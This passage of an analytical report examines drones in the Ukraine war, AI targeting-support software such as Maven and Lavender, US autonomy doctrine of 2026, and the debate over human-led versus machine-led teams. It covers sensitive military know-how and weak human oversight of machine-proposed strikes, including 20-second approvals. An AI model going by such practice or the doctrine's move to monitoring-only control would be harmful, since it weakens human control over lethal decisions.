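The videos make this better evidence than most wartime casualty claims, but the percentage is less reliable than the count. It divides filmed hits by an estimate of total losses, and both numbers come from one side in the war. The points give units a reason to claim every casualty they can. The percentage may also be biased towards drones, because an FPV films its own attack while a mine or an artillery shell does not. If the General Staff misses some of the men killed by shells, the drones' share will be too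 high.

Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official now at a Kyiv think tank, gave a similar estimate in May 2026, attributing 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties to drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026). He may have relied on the same official data, so his estimate adds little independent support. It is reasonable to believe that drones cause most Russian casualties, but not that a change from 70 to 75 percent is meaningful.

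The figure also understates the contribution of reconnaissance drones, because casualties are counted as the artillery's when a drone finds the target and a howitzer destroys it. Watling considers constant observation from the air the most transformative part of the war, ahead of FPV drones.

### Attacks without infantry

Ukraine's first all-machine attack took place near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) relayed the first announcement, which gave neither the date of the attack nor the positions it destroyed. The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) draws on interviews with officers who took part. Their brigade, Khartiia, had a week to organise the attack, and one of the officers had expected it to fail.

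The brigade used about 30 drones, including ground robots with explosives or machine guns, large copters that dropped bombs, and FPVs, one of them fitted with an assault rifle. Fewer than 100 people took part, including planners and support staff, or roughly three for each machine. The brigade used no swarm software, and every drone had its own operator. The pilots sat in several places and coordinated through a shared video feed.

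After three rehearsals and days of planning, the attack took an hour or two. A ground robot exploded among the Russian defences in dense forest, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault* reports that the blast also cleared enough trees for drones overhead to see the whole position. The Russians fired at the machines but destroyed none, though two got stuck in mud, one of them on its way back. Ukrainian infantry then occupied the position and still held it the following February.

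The story comes from the brigade itself, and UNITED24 is a state-linked outlet. But the officers' account is modest. They describe a well-rehearsed attack that kept infantry out of the most dangerous hour but needed them afterward to hold the ground.

In the summer of 2025, another unit in the Kharkiv region sent small robots, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, towards a Russian trench. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes how a drone dropped a bomb to clear the way and one robot blew itself up while the others waited. Two Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender, then walked to Ukrainian lines as prisoners.

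That summer a single robot with a heavy machine gun also defended a road junction for 45 days. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), a drone overhead spotted approaching Russians and passed their positions to the robot's remote operator. Most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them, so people presumably recharged and reloaded this one during the defense.

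In February 2026, a regiment of Ukraine's Khartiia Corps killed about ten Russians in a position near Kupiansk without sending in a soldier. Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* quotes the corps as saying that dozens of planners, scouts, operators, engineers and mechanics worked on the operation.

The largest reported attack is also the most doubtful. Russian channels claimed that 28 ground robots attacked near Lyman in late October 2026, most of them carrying grenade launchers and eight carrying explosives, and that Russian drones destroyed them all. Defence24 could not confirm the number or the outcome in *28 robots for an assault?* (2026). If the Russian account is accurate, it suggests that such attacks depend heavily on surprise, which the Lyman force lacked, unlike the force at Lyptsi.

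Robots do these jobs more safely than infantry, but not with fewer people. Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* makes this point about staffing, and RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) agrees that remote operation doesn't drastically reduce the personnel an army needs. RAND expects ground robots to be most useful in support for the foreseeable future, because wheels and tracks can't cross much of the ground that a person can climb or wade through. Use so far fits this forecast. Ukraine counted more than 9,000 ground-robot missions in March 2026, up from 2,900 in November. Deccan Herald describes them all as armed-vehicle missions, but Reuters' similar figure for January, more than 7,000, includes supply runs and evacuations, so attacks were probably a small part of the total.

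### What the software does

| Task | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|
| Flying an FPV towards a target | Pilot, by radio or fibre-optic cable |
| Steering it over the last stretch | Pilot, or software on some drones and against some targets |
| Navigating a long-range one-way drone | Software |
| Driving a ground robot | Operator |
| Spotting people and vehicles on video | Operator, sometimes with software that highlights them |
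| Choosing what to attack | People |

Terminal guidance software steers an FPV drone through the last stretch of its flight because the radio link is weakest just before impact. By then the drone is flying low, where hills and trees block the signal, and is close to any jammer protecting the target. With a method called "pixel lock", the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. The software then tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the pilot loses the video feed.

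Good figures on how often pixel lock works are scarce. Watling reports operators' opinions, mostly unfavourable, instead of a hit rate. One experienced officer said his pilots would never use pixel lock if they could keep their video, because against most targets it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness". Operators thought it more useful against air defence systems, antennas and other drones, which have regular outlines.

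These opinions are good evidence that a pilot with a clear picture does better than the software. They are weaker evidence about the situation engineers designed the software for, when the pilot has lost the picture and would otherwise miss, so even a poor chance of hitting would be an improvement.

Pixel lock takes over the steering but leaves the choice of target to the pilot. Under the US directive on autonomous weapons, it makes an FPV a semi-autonomous weapon, much like a fire-and-forget missile. Long-range one-way drones, which Watling calls powered bombs, have no pilot and do more by themselves. They navigate by comparing the observed terrain or camera images with the expected ones, by tracking their own motion, by satellite navigation, or by homing in on a target's radio emissions. Ukrainian units told Watling that these drones have a low success rate and are easy to intercept, though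 firing many of them can reveal where the enemy's air defences are and use up their ammunition.

Jamming has also encouraged the use of fibre-optic cable, which requires no extra autonomy. The cable unrolls behind the drone or robot and carries video and commands, so the pilot keeps control until impact. RAND notes that the cable limits range and that a blast or rough ground can cut it. Fibre-optic drones still show that forces can respond to electronic warfare without shifting decisions to software.

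### New forces and new manuals

Ukraine made drones a separate branch of its military, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, has said that his units cause more than a third of Russian losses with 2 percent of the armed forces' personnel, according to Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026). By his later count, in UA.News' *Unmanned aerial systems killed more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November* (2026), they caused 13,468 casualties in September, 29 percent of the General Staff's total for the month and about two-fifths of the casualties that the Defence Ministry attributed to drones. Ordinary brigades therefore still do most of the drone fighting. The 2 percent also excludes the infantry who keep Russian soldiers from reaching the pilots.

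The US Army has not fought a war like the one in Ukraine, but it is trying to learn from it. *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (U.S. Army, 30 March 2026) announced an overhaul of the Army's manuals in which soldiers receive new drones first and their experience then shapes the doctrine. The Army had already revised its main operations manual in March 2025. That edition tells commanders to protect their troops against constant observation, and to let a sensor, an uncrewed system or the smallest possible element make first contact with the enemy. A manual on using small drones was close to publication in March 2026, and the Army was revising another on defeating them.

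Alexei Hoffman, a former Army forward observer who later advised on training in Ukraine, argues at the Modern War Institute that the overhaul focuses on the aircraft and neglects the people who decide what to do with its video. In 2023 he watched two Ukrainian soldiers find a target, check for friendly troops, direct the guns and correct their aim in ninety seconds. The US Army spreads this work across a team. Its manuals let an observer call for artillery fire through a drone, but they don't describe the qualifications the observer needs. Hoffman wants the Army to create a trained "unmanned fires observer" so that commanders know whom they can trust with approval.

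In his example, control moves from many people to a few, and the machine supplies the view. More control may shift to software next. Soldiers have already tested Project Shrike, a US Army program that identifies a target in drone video and writes the request for fire, which a soldier then accepts or rejects.

Some officers have a more conservative plan. In *Infantry Doctrine Proposal*, Naudet, Baird and colleagues (2025) recommend giving each infantry company a drone section modelled on its mortar section. They insist that drones should complement the company's existing weapons without replacing any. Some of these officers work on Shrike, so their restraint doesn't come from a dislike of the technology.

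The Pentagon's most ambitious response, an Autonomous Warfare Command, is still being planned. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and it would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that at the start of December a temporary team called Project Agincourt was designing the command. The Pentagon intended to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027.

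A new command of this kind needs a law from Congress. According to the November memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers without one. Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army, though Vincent notes that France won the Hundred Years' War.

### Are drones as decisive as they look?

Euromaidan Press (2026) credits $500 drones with halting any sustained Russian advance. Russia took about 260 square kilometres between February and July 2026, barely a fifth of what it had taken in the same months of 2025. However, ISW attributes Ukraine's better results to several causes, including improved planning, attacks on Russian air defences and supply lines, and SpaceX's decision to block Russian forces from its Starlink satellite internet.

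Sceptics also have good evidence that older weapons still do things drones can't. FPVs don't work in bad weather and carry too little explosive to destroy many targets, and jammers can keep radio-controlled ones out of an area. Howitzers and mortars fire in fog, are immune to jamming and can collapse a bunker. Watling found that laser-guided shells were especially valuable against dug-in drone pilots. FPVs can also be slower than mortars. A trained mortar crew needs only minutes, but Hoffman cites Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served in a Ukrainian FPV team and wrote that arranging a strike could take more than thirty minutes, much of it spent making sure that friendly teams didn't jam one another.

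The most successful Ukrainian assaults combine drones with artillery, tanks and infantry. Watling describes a method that takes five to ten days. Drones first locate the enemy's guns, jammers and drone pilots, and artillery and drones attack them. Bomber drones then mine the roads into the position, and FPV drones strike its defenders and keep them from moving. The attackers often assault in bad weather and jam heavily, although this also hampers their own drones. At this stage they rely mostly on artillery, tanks, infantry and machine guns mounted on ground robots.

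Two commanders estimated that attackers lose 5 to 10 percent of their force in successful attacks of this kind, compared with up to 50 percent in failed attacks that don't use the method. The comparison overstates the method's benefit, because failed attacks would probably bring heavier losses whatever the tactics, but it shows that experienced officers don't want to fight with drones alone.

Another objection is that Ukraine's front suits drones unusually well. It has moved slowly since late 2023, which gives drone crews time to dig in, set up heavy equipment and learn the ground. An army advancing thirty kilometres a day would leave much of this preparation behind. Watling doubts that NATO forces preparing for a different kind of campaign should copy what most Ukrainian units do. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told Reuters that it was too early to write off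 the tank, since another technical change could make movement possible again.

Armoured attacks have begun to return. In March 2026, according to ISW, Ukrainian vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions in the south. But the way these attacks are returning supports the view that drones are central to operations. iDNES.cz's *Půda promrzla, Rusové zaútočili v obrněncích. Ukrajinci je rozstříleli*, a Czech report from December, describes how a Ukrainian corps near Lyman spent several weeks killing Russian drone crews before it sent in its Leopard tanks. The front is also slow partly because drones make it too dangerous to gather a large force nearby, so the static front isn't an independent explanation for the drones' success.

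The sceptics are right that drones can't win ground by themselves, and probably right that a better-supplied Ukraine would use fewer of them. They are less convincing when they treat jamming and artillery as rivals to the drone, because much of that jamming and shelling now serves to blind drones or kill their crews.

Ryan and Hinote argue in *Uncrewed Systems and the Transformation of U.S. Warfighting Capacity* that drones transform war only in combination with digital command systems and a wide network of sensors. The trouble Russia had after losing Starlink fits this view. Drones are useful weapons even when only their pilots see the video, but commanders can see where the enemy is thinly spread when a thousand drones feed a shared map.

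### If the drones stopped flying

If every Ukrainian drone stopped working tomorrow, artillery and mines would still kill attackers, but the gunners would lose most of their view of the battlefield. Russia could again gather vehicles and infantry near the front, and Ukraine has too few soldiers in its foxholes to stop them. Drones are therefore central to Ukraine's defence by the loss test, as are the infantry, because only they can hold a village.

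Drones are more clearly central by the test of limits. Their range determines how far from the front drivers have to leave their trucks and how long wounded soldiers wait for a surgeon. Their poor performance in fog helps determine which day an assault takes place, and the width of ground robots helps determine how wide trenches are. The result of the output test depends on the operation. Drones inflict about 70 percent of Russian casualties and find many of the targets for other weapons, but the main output of an attack to retake land is captured ground, for which infantry and their armoured vehicles still matter as much as drones.

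Control has shifted toward machines much less than operational centrality has, since people choose nearly all the targets and steer most of the drones until they hit. Ukraine's defence therefore depends on its pilots as well as their machines, and killing a pilot does more damage than shooting down a drone. Jamming and a shortage of people both give Ukraine reason to hand more of the flying to software. A drone that needs its own pilot can't make up for a missing soldier unless someone is free to fly it.

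## Software that proposes targets, and the US doctrine of 2026

In Ukraine, the pilot who attacks a target has usually seen it on video. Officers in a large headquarters more often choose from a list of targets that *decision-support systems* helped draw up. These systems propose or rank options for a person to approve, so they influence which targets reach the people who can order a strike.

### From sensor data to strike

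The US military follows six steps, which soldiers call a kill chain, to attack a target that may soon move. The table shows a typical division of the work, though it varies between systems and headquarters.

| Step | What the software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches images and signals and marks likely objects | Choose where to look and what to look for |
| Fix | Works out the location and compares it with other records | **Confirm** what the object is |
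| Track | Follows the object from one sensor to the next | Step in if the software loses it |
| Target | Ranks targets and suggests a weapon and a unit | Check the law, the rules of engagement and nearby civilians, then **approve or refuse** |
| Engage | Sends the coordinates to the unit | Fire |
| Assess | Compares images from before and after | Decide whether to strike again |

Suppose the software marks a shape in a satellite image as a rocket launcher. It finds a record of a radio signal from the same field an hour earlier and lists the launcher with a score of 82 out of 100. An analyst opens the image and agrees. The software then lists the artillery batteries and aircraft in range, quickest first. A targeting officer picks a battery, a lawyer checks what else is near the field, and the commander approves the strike.

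On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this software works at level 3, because it recommends an option but the officer chooses among several. If it prepared the whole strike and waited for someone to press "accept", it would work at level 5. An engineer could make that change by redesigning a screen, without changing the rules about who approves strikes.

Directive 3000.09 barely covers this kind of software, because a person still selects the target. A guided missile that the battery fires at the launcher counts as semi-autonomous no matter how much of the earlier work the software did.

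### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that could spot objects in drone video. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir. The system puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and passes approved ones to the units that will attack them.

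The best-known claim about Maven comes from exercises by the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the efficiency of the more than 2,000 targeting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The claim is plausible, but the comparison is loose. The corps didn't run the same exercise with 2,000 people and no software. Computers and communications had improved a great deal since 2003, so some of the reduction in staff probably had nothing to do with AI. An exercise also puts no real civilians at risk. The figure is better evidence that a small team can process many targets than that it can judge them as well as a large team.

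Katrina Manson's 2024 reporting for Bloomberg gives a more modest figure. One of the corps' targeting officers estimated that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. According to corps figures that Manson also reported, people correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. By his estimate, then, the officer could approve targets faster with help from software that was worse than people at recognising tanks. The software has changed since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its accuracy today.

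The chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that this kind of software had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024, and that people checked its output at every step.

The public evidence for 2026 is thinner. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a New Yorker report that a person needed four clicks in Maven to get from identifying a target to destroying it. The number of clicks doesn't show how much checking took place, since an officer might spend an hour on checks between the second click and the third. A Bloomberg report that NDTV republished in June says American forces used Anthropic's AI tools in operations against Iran. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also mentions AI-powered systems in Venezuela. Neither account connects a particular strike to a proposal from software.

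That gap matters because of a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. The school was next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. According to Small Wars Journal, the building had been part of the Guard's compound until 2016 at the latest. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Kevin Baker argued in The Guardian that Maven had targeted the school because of outdated information. His claim is commentary, not an official finding, and Bloomberg's report doesn't attribute the strike to AI. But any system of this type could make the kind of error he describes, and checking the target against the same outdated database wouldn't reveal it.

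### Lavender

The most detailed account of people approving a machine's targets comes from Israel. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published Yuval Abraham's investigation of a program called Lavender. Abraham had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

The officers described software that searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's population. It scored nearly every person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Other software alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, and aircraft often bombed him there with his family.

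About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, the army let them adopt Lavender's list without checking the intelligence behind each name. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. He did dozens a day and thought he contributed nothing beyond a "stamp of approval". The people wrongly listed included police officers and civil defence workers, whose communication patterns resembled those of militants, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

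The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. In a statement to The Guardian, which reported the officers' accounts, the IDF described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack. It added that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and IDF rules.

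These accounts contradict each other about what Lavender does. They conflict less about checking, because an army can require an independent examination while some of its officers spend only 20 seconds on it. Six officers described the same practice, which is substantial evidence that it existed, though they spoke anonymously and outsiders can't inspect the records. The error rate is less certain than the 20-second checks. It depends on what the staff who checked the sample accepted as proof of membership, and a loose standard would have made Lavender look more accurate than it was.

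### Seconds per decision

The average time available for each decision follows from the number of proposals and the number of people reviewing them.

**Seconds per decision = (reviewers × seconds each one works) ÷ (proposals × approvals each one needs)**

The table assumes that reviewers work eight hours a day and do nothing else.

| Proposals a day | 5 reviewers, one approval each | 5 reviewers, two approvals each | 20 reviewers, one approval each |
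|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 minutes | 12 minutes | 96 minutes |
| 1,000 | 144 seconds | 72 seconds | 9.6 minutes |
| 5,000 | 29 seconds | 14 seconds | 115 seconds |

Requiring a second approval halves the time available for each review unless the headquarters adds reviewers. Two hurried people may catch fewer errors than one person with time to think, particularly if the second assumes that the first has checked.

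Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If all 20 members of the team reviewed targets, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If only five of them had the authority to approve a strike, each would get 18 seconds. At the same rate, the 2,000 people of 2003 could in theory have spent two hours on each decision.

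Ten reviewers spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 of Lavender's names in less than three working days. At ten minutes per name, they would need about 77 working days. So a commander who wanted thousands of targets quickly had a strong reason to accept short reviews.

A shortage of time only partly explains the 20 seconds, since an officer who reviews 45 targets a day at that speed finishes in 15 minutes. He surely had other duties, but his account suggests that the army had also told its officers how little checking it expected, and doubling the number of reviewers would not have changed that.

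If 10 percent of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 wrong names at its peak. This isn't an estimate of deaths, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list. To reduce the share of wrong names to 1 percent, reviewers would have had to catch about nine in ten of them without rejecting any correct ones. The students in Skitka and colleagues' study caught only about a third of the bad recommendations, even though they had accurate gauges to check. Checking that a target is a man would catch far fewer of the wrong names, because most of the people listed by mistake were presumably men too.

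### How a list steers the person who approves it

A reviewer can correct a bad proposal from targeting software, but usually can't tell when the software has left out a target. Suppose the software scores 200 vehicles in a valley and shows the reviewer the 30 that score above 80. The commander has missiles for ten, so the reviewer starts at the top of the list, rejects four vehicles, approves the next ten and stops. A person has approved every strike, but nobody has looked at the other 170 vehicles, including a rocket launcher under a net that fires that evening.

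The order of the list also matters, because the missiles ran out before the reviewer reached the end. If the software had ranked vehicles by how easy they were to hit rather than how dangerous they were, the same careful reviewer would have approved a different set of ten.

Whoever sets the threshold has more influence over the attack than the reviewer does. Lowering it from 80 to 70 might add fifty vehicles, most of them less certain. Officers who used Lavender told Abraham that the number of targets depended on where the army set the threshold, and that their superiors pressed them for more targets. Setting the threshold is a form of human control that van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control. But the person who sets it never sees the individual targets, and the reviewer who sees them may not know where it is set or why.

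The screen also makes a proposal easier to approve than to refuse, because the software has already gathered the evidence for approving it. To refuse, the reviewer has to find something the screen doesn't show, and perhaps explain the delay to a superior. The approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are resisting this pressure, since a rate of 98 percent could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the proposals. Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners, so they insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray display to see who notices. A headquarters could test its reviewers in a similar way.

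None of this is unique to software. A commander in 2003 also saw only the targets that a staff had chosen to put forward, and that staff made mistakes. Software could catch some of them. According to NDTV, several targeting experts hope that automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for a person to examine. This would be useful because it would give the reviewer evidence from outside the military's own database. But in 2003 a commander could ask an analyst why a building was on the list. A hundred analysts were also unlikely to share the same blind spot, whereas one program can repeat the same mistake in every proposal.

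### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The US military's joint targeting doctrine sets out how all the services decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised document is unclassified but not public, so outsiders know it mainly through a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. It predicts that this will develop into "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

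"Monitoring" could mean that a person can veto a strike, as the crew of a Patriot battery can in automatic mode. It could also mean that the person only watches, in which case nobody controls the individual strike. The passages Bloomberg quotes don't make clear which the Pentagon means.

The same document warns the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It calls reliance on AI alone a serious moral and legal problem that requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide any. An appendix adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking" and makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

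These warnings are sensible, but they conflict with the doctrine's aim of shortening the time between detecting a target and shooting at it. If the number of proposals grows faster than the number of reviewers, each review gets shorter. The doctrine could resolve the conflict by setting a minimum review time or a maximum number of proposals per reviewer, but Bloomberg reports no such limits.

Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the new chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The chapter doesn't authorise any particular weapon, but it matters because doctrine influences what the services buy and how they train. The official's statement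 doesn't specify which decisions are critical. If approving a strike is critical but deciding what goes on the target list is not, the statement is compatible with everything that the officers who used Lavender described.

On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced new AI tools for targeting and battle management. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the Pentagon was building a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) while keeping human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

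### The overdue directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly aims to speed up the use of AI in national security. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A system could meet that definition without a person approving its actions in advance.

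The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon by insisting that its technology wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Control of a targeting system therefore depends partly on its supplier, and the 2023 directive's definitions of operator and target don't address the supplier's role.

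The 90 days ended on 3 September. By the start of December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive, which left the 2023 text as the only public version. It may have finished a revision privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the defense secretary must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress should find out about a revision even if the public doesn't.

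A new directive might not affect Maven anyway. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government should treat a software kill chain as a weapon system and update its definition of autonomous weapons to match. This would close a gap in the present reviews, which can examine a missile but ignore the program that chose where to send it. The new definition would need a limit, because weather forecasts and fuel spreadsheets also influence which targets an air force attacks, and covering them would make the definition useless. A narrower rule could cover only software that names or ranks particular people and objects as targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, agrees that the existing definitions cause confusion but prefers to update them.

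### The Senate's proposed rules

Congress may act before the Pentagon does. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill, which includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules as largely endorsing the Pentagon's plans while requiring human responsibility. They would write the directive's review process into law and require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. They would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

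The most useful rule for decision-support software would require systems to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets. After a strike like the one in Minab, such a record could show investigators whether software had proposed the target and how old its information was. The committee also wants a central collection of failures and near misses, which would have been useful to Patriot crews before 2003.

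The wording leaves room for exceptions. A Senate bill with similar requirements, S. 4682 (GovInfo), applies them only "to the maximum extent practicable" and allows for supervision "when appropriate given system design". A designer could therefore build a system too fast for anyone to supervise, then argue that supervision wasn't appropriate to its design. The committee would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

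None of these rules was law at the start of December. A Senate vote to begin debating the defense bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported in late November that work on a compromise between the House and Senate versions was under way. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers still trying to add provisions on chip exports. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. If the present Congress doesn't pass the bill before then, the next one will have to start again.

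Written rules also need people to apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten projects said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. According to the auditors, the office that teaches the rest of the Pentagon about these principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the positions by February 2026.

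### What a headquarters depends on

The answer to the loss test changes over time. If Maven failed tomorrow, the aircraft and artillery would still work, and officers could plan strikes as they did in 2003. But 20 people can't do the work of 2,000 by hand. The software becomes central once an army has moved the other 1,980 to different jobs, and the army may not find out how much it depends on the software until an outage. Israel had bombed Gaza in earlier wars without marking tens of thousands of individuals. According to Abraham's sources, it had previously targeted only senior commanders in their homes. If their account is right, the Israeli air force could have kept bombing without Lavender, but it could not have carried out a campaign against so many low-ranking men.

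Under the limits test, people are the main limit. Software can produce proposals faster than anyone can read them, so reviewers set the pace as long as their approval is required and they take the review seriously. The doctrine's future systems would remove that limit by having people monitor instead of approve. The software also has limits, such as old records and poor recognition in snow, but these affect which targets appear on the list more than how quickly the headquarters works through it.

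By the output test, the software is central to finding and ranking targets, while aircraft, artillery and their crews still destroy them. The software's role is therefore easy to underestimate. A Patriot battery in automatic mode visibly fires by itself, whereas a strike from a software-generated list looks like any other, with an officer's approval on record and a crew firing the weapon. If the officer had 20 seconds to decide and no other information, the software had more influence over who died than the officer or the crew.

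## Will humans lead the team? The argument tested on the cases

People kept formal authority over lethal force in all five military cases, from the Apache gunner to the officer approving names on a list. Whether they will keep leading is disputed. Paul Scharre expects people to lead teams of machines and calls such a team a *centaur*, after the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect machines to direct teams of people and name these teams after the *minotaur*, which had a bull's head on a man's body.

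### The case for the centaur

In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) argues that humans and machines together should outperform either alone because they have different strengths. Machines are fast, precise and suited to repetitive work in orderly surroundings. But they are "brittle", meaning that a program that beats people at a narrow task can fail badly in a situation its programmers didn't plan for. People are slower but cope much better with surprises and ambiguity.

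Scharre thinks people would command at the level of the mission and leave many individual tasks to machines. A pilot, for example, might direct several aircraft with a keyboard instead of flying one by hand. One of his models is C-RAM, an American radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. It can find and engage targets unaided, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. He also accepts that people might increasingly supervise such weapons on the loop.

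In 2015 he wrote that machines would keep these weaknesses "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks. Those advances have since happened, and armed forces are now buying language models and image-recognition software built on neural networks, so the limits he described need checking again.

### What happened to the chess pairs

Scharre's main evidence came from chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults a program before choosing each move. In a Breaking Defense article that Scharre's think tank excerpted, Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, described how two amateurs with three PCs won a $20,000 tournament against supercomputers and grandmasters. Kasparov, quoted in *Effective Generative AI* (2024), explained that a weak player with a machine and a good way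 of working could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player who used a machine badly. In *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, a press note of November 2015, Scharre wrote that people and machines playing together were the strongest chess players in the world, and predicted that such teams would also win in combat.

The pairs' advantage was already fading by then. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers*, citing the economist Tyler Cowen, reports that in 2008 a person with a computer generally beat a computer alone in a 90-minute game. The person could rule out moves that weren't worth the computer's time and compare the advice of different programs. This help mattered less as the programs improved. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), Kasparov noticed that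 players who had once supplied the strategy were increasingly doing "quality control". By 2024 a program had taken over even the choice between programs, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). Collaboration lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have almost unlimited time. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes people and programs researching openings together.

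Military writers were slower to give up the chess comparison. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) still proposed advanced chess as a model for military AI. A year later Scharre himself abandoned the model as a description of chess, saying in the US Army War College's *AI* (2023), a recorded discussion with Sparrow, that "the human does not add any value in chess" and just gets in the way. He pointed instead to Kasparov's newer "shepherd" model, in which a person picks the right AI for each job and then lets it work.

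This removes Scharre's best evidence but doesn't refute his argument. A chess program never faces conditions it wasn't built for, because the rules don't change and neither player can hide a piece or interfere with the other's view of the board. In war, machines constantly face such conditions, and Scharre wanted people in the team to handle them. But the history of human-computer chess teams also shows that a human-led team can be the best available for a decade and then stop being so, once the person no longer contributes something the machine lacks.

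### The case for the minotaur

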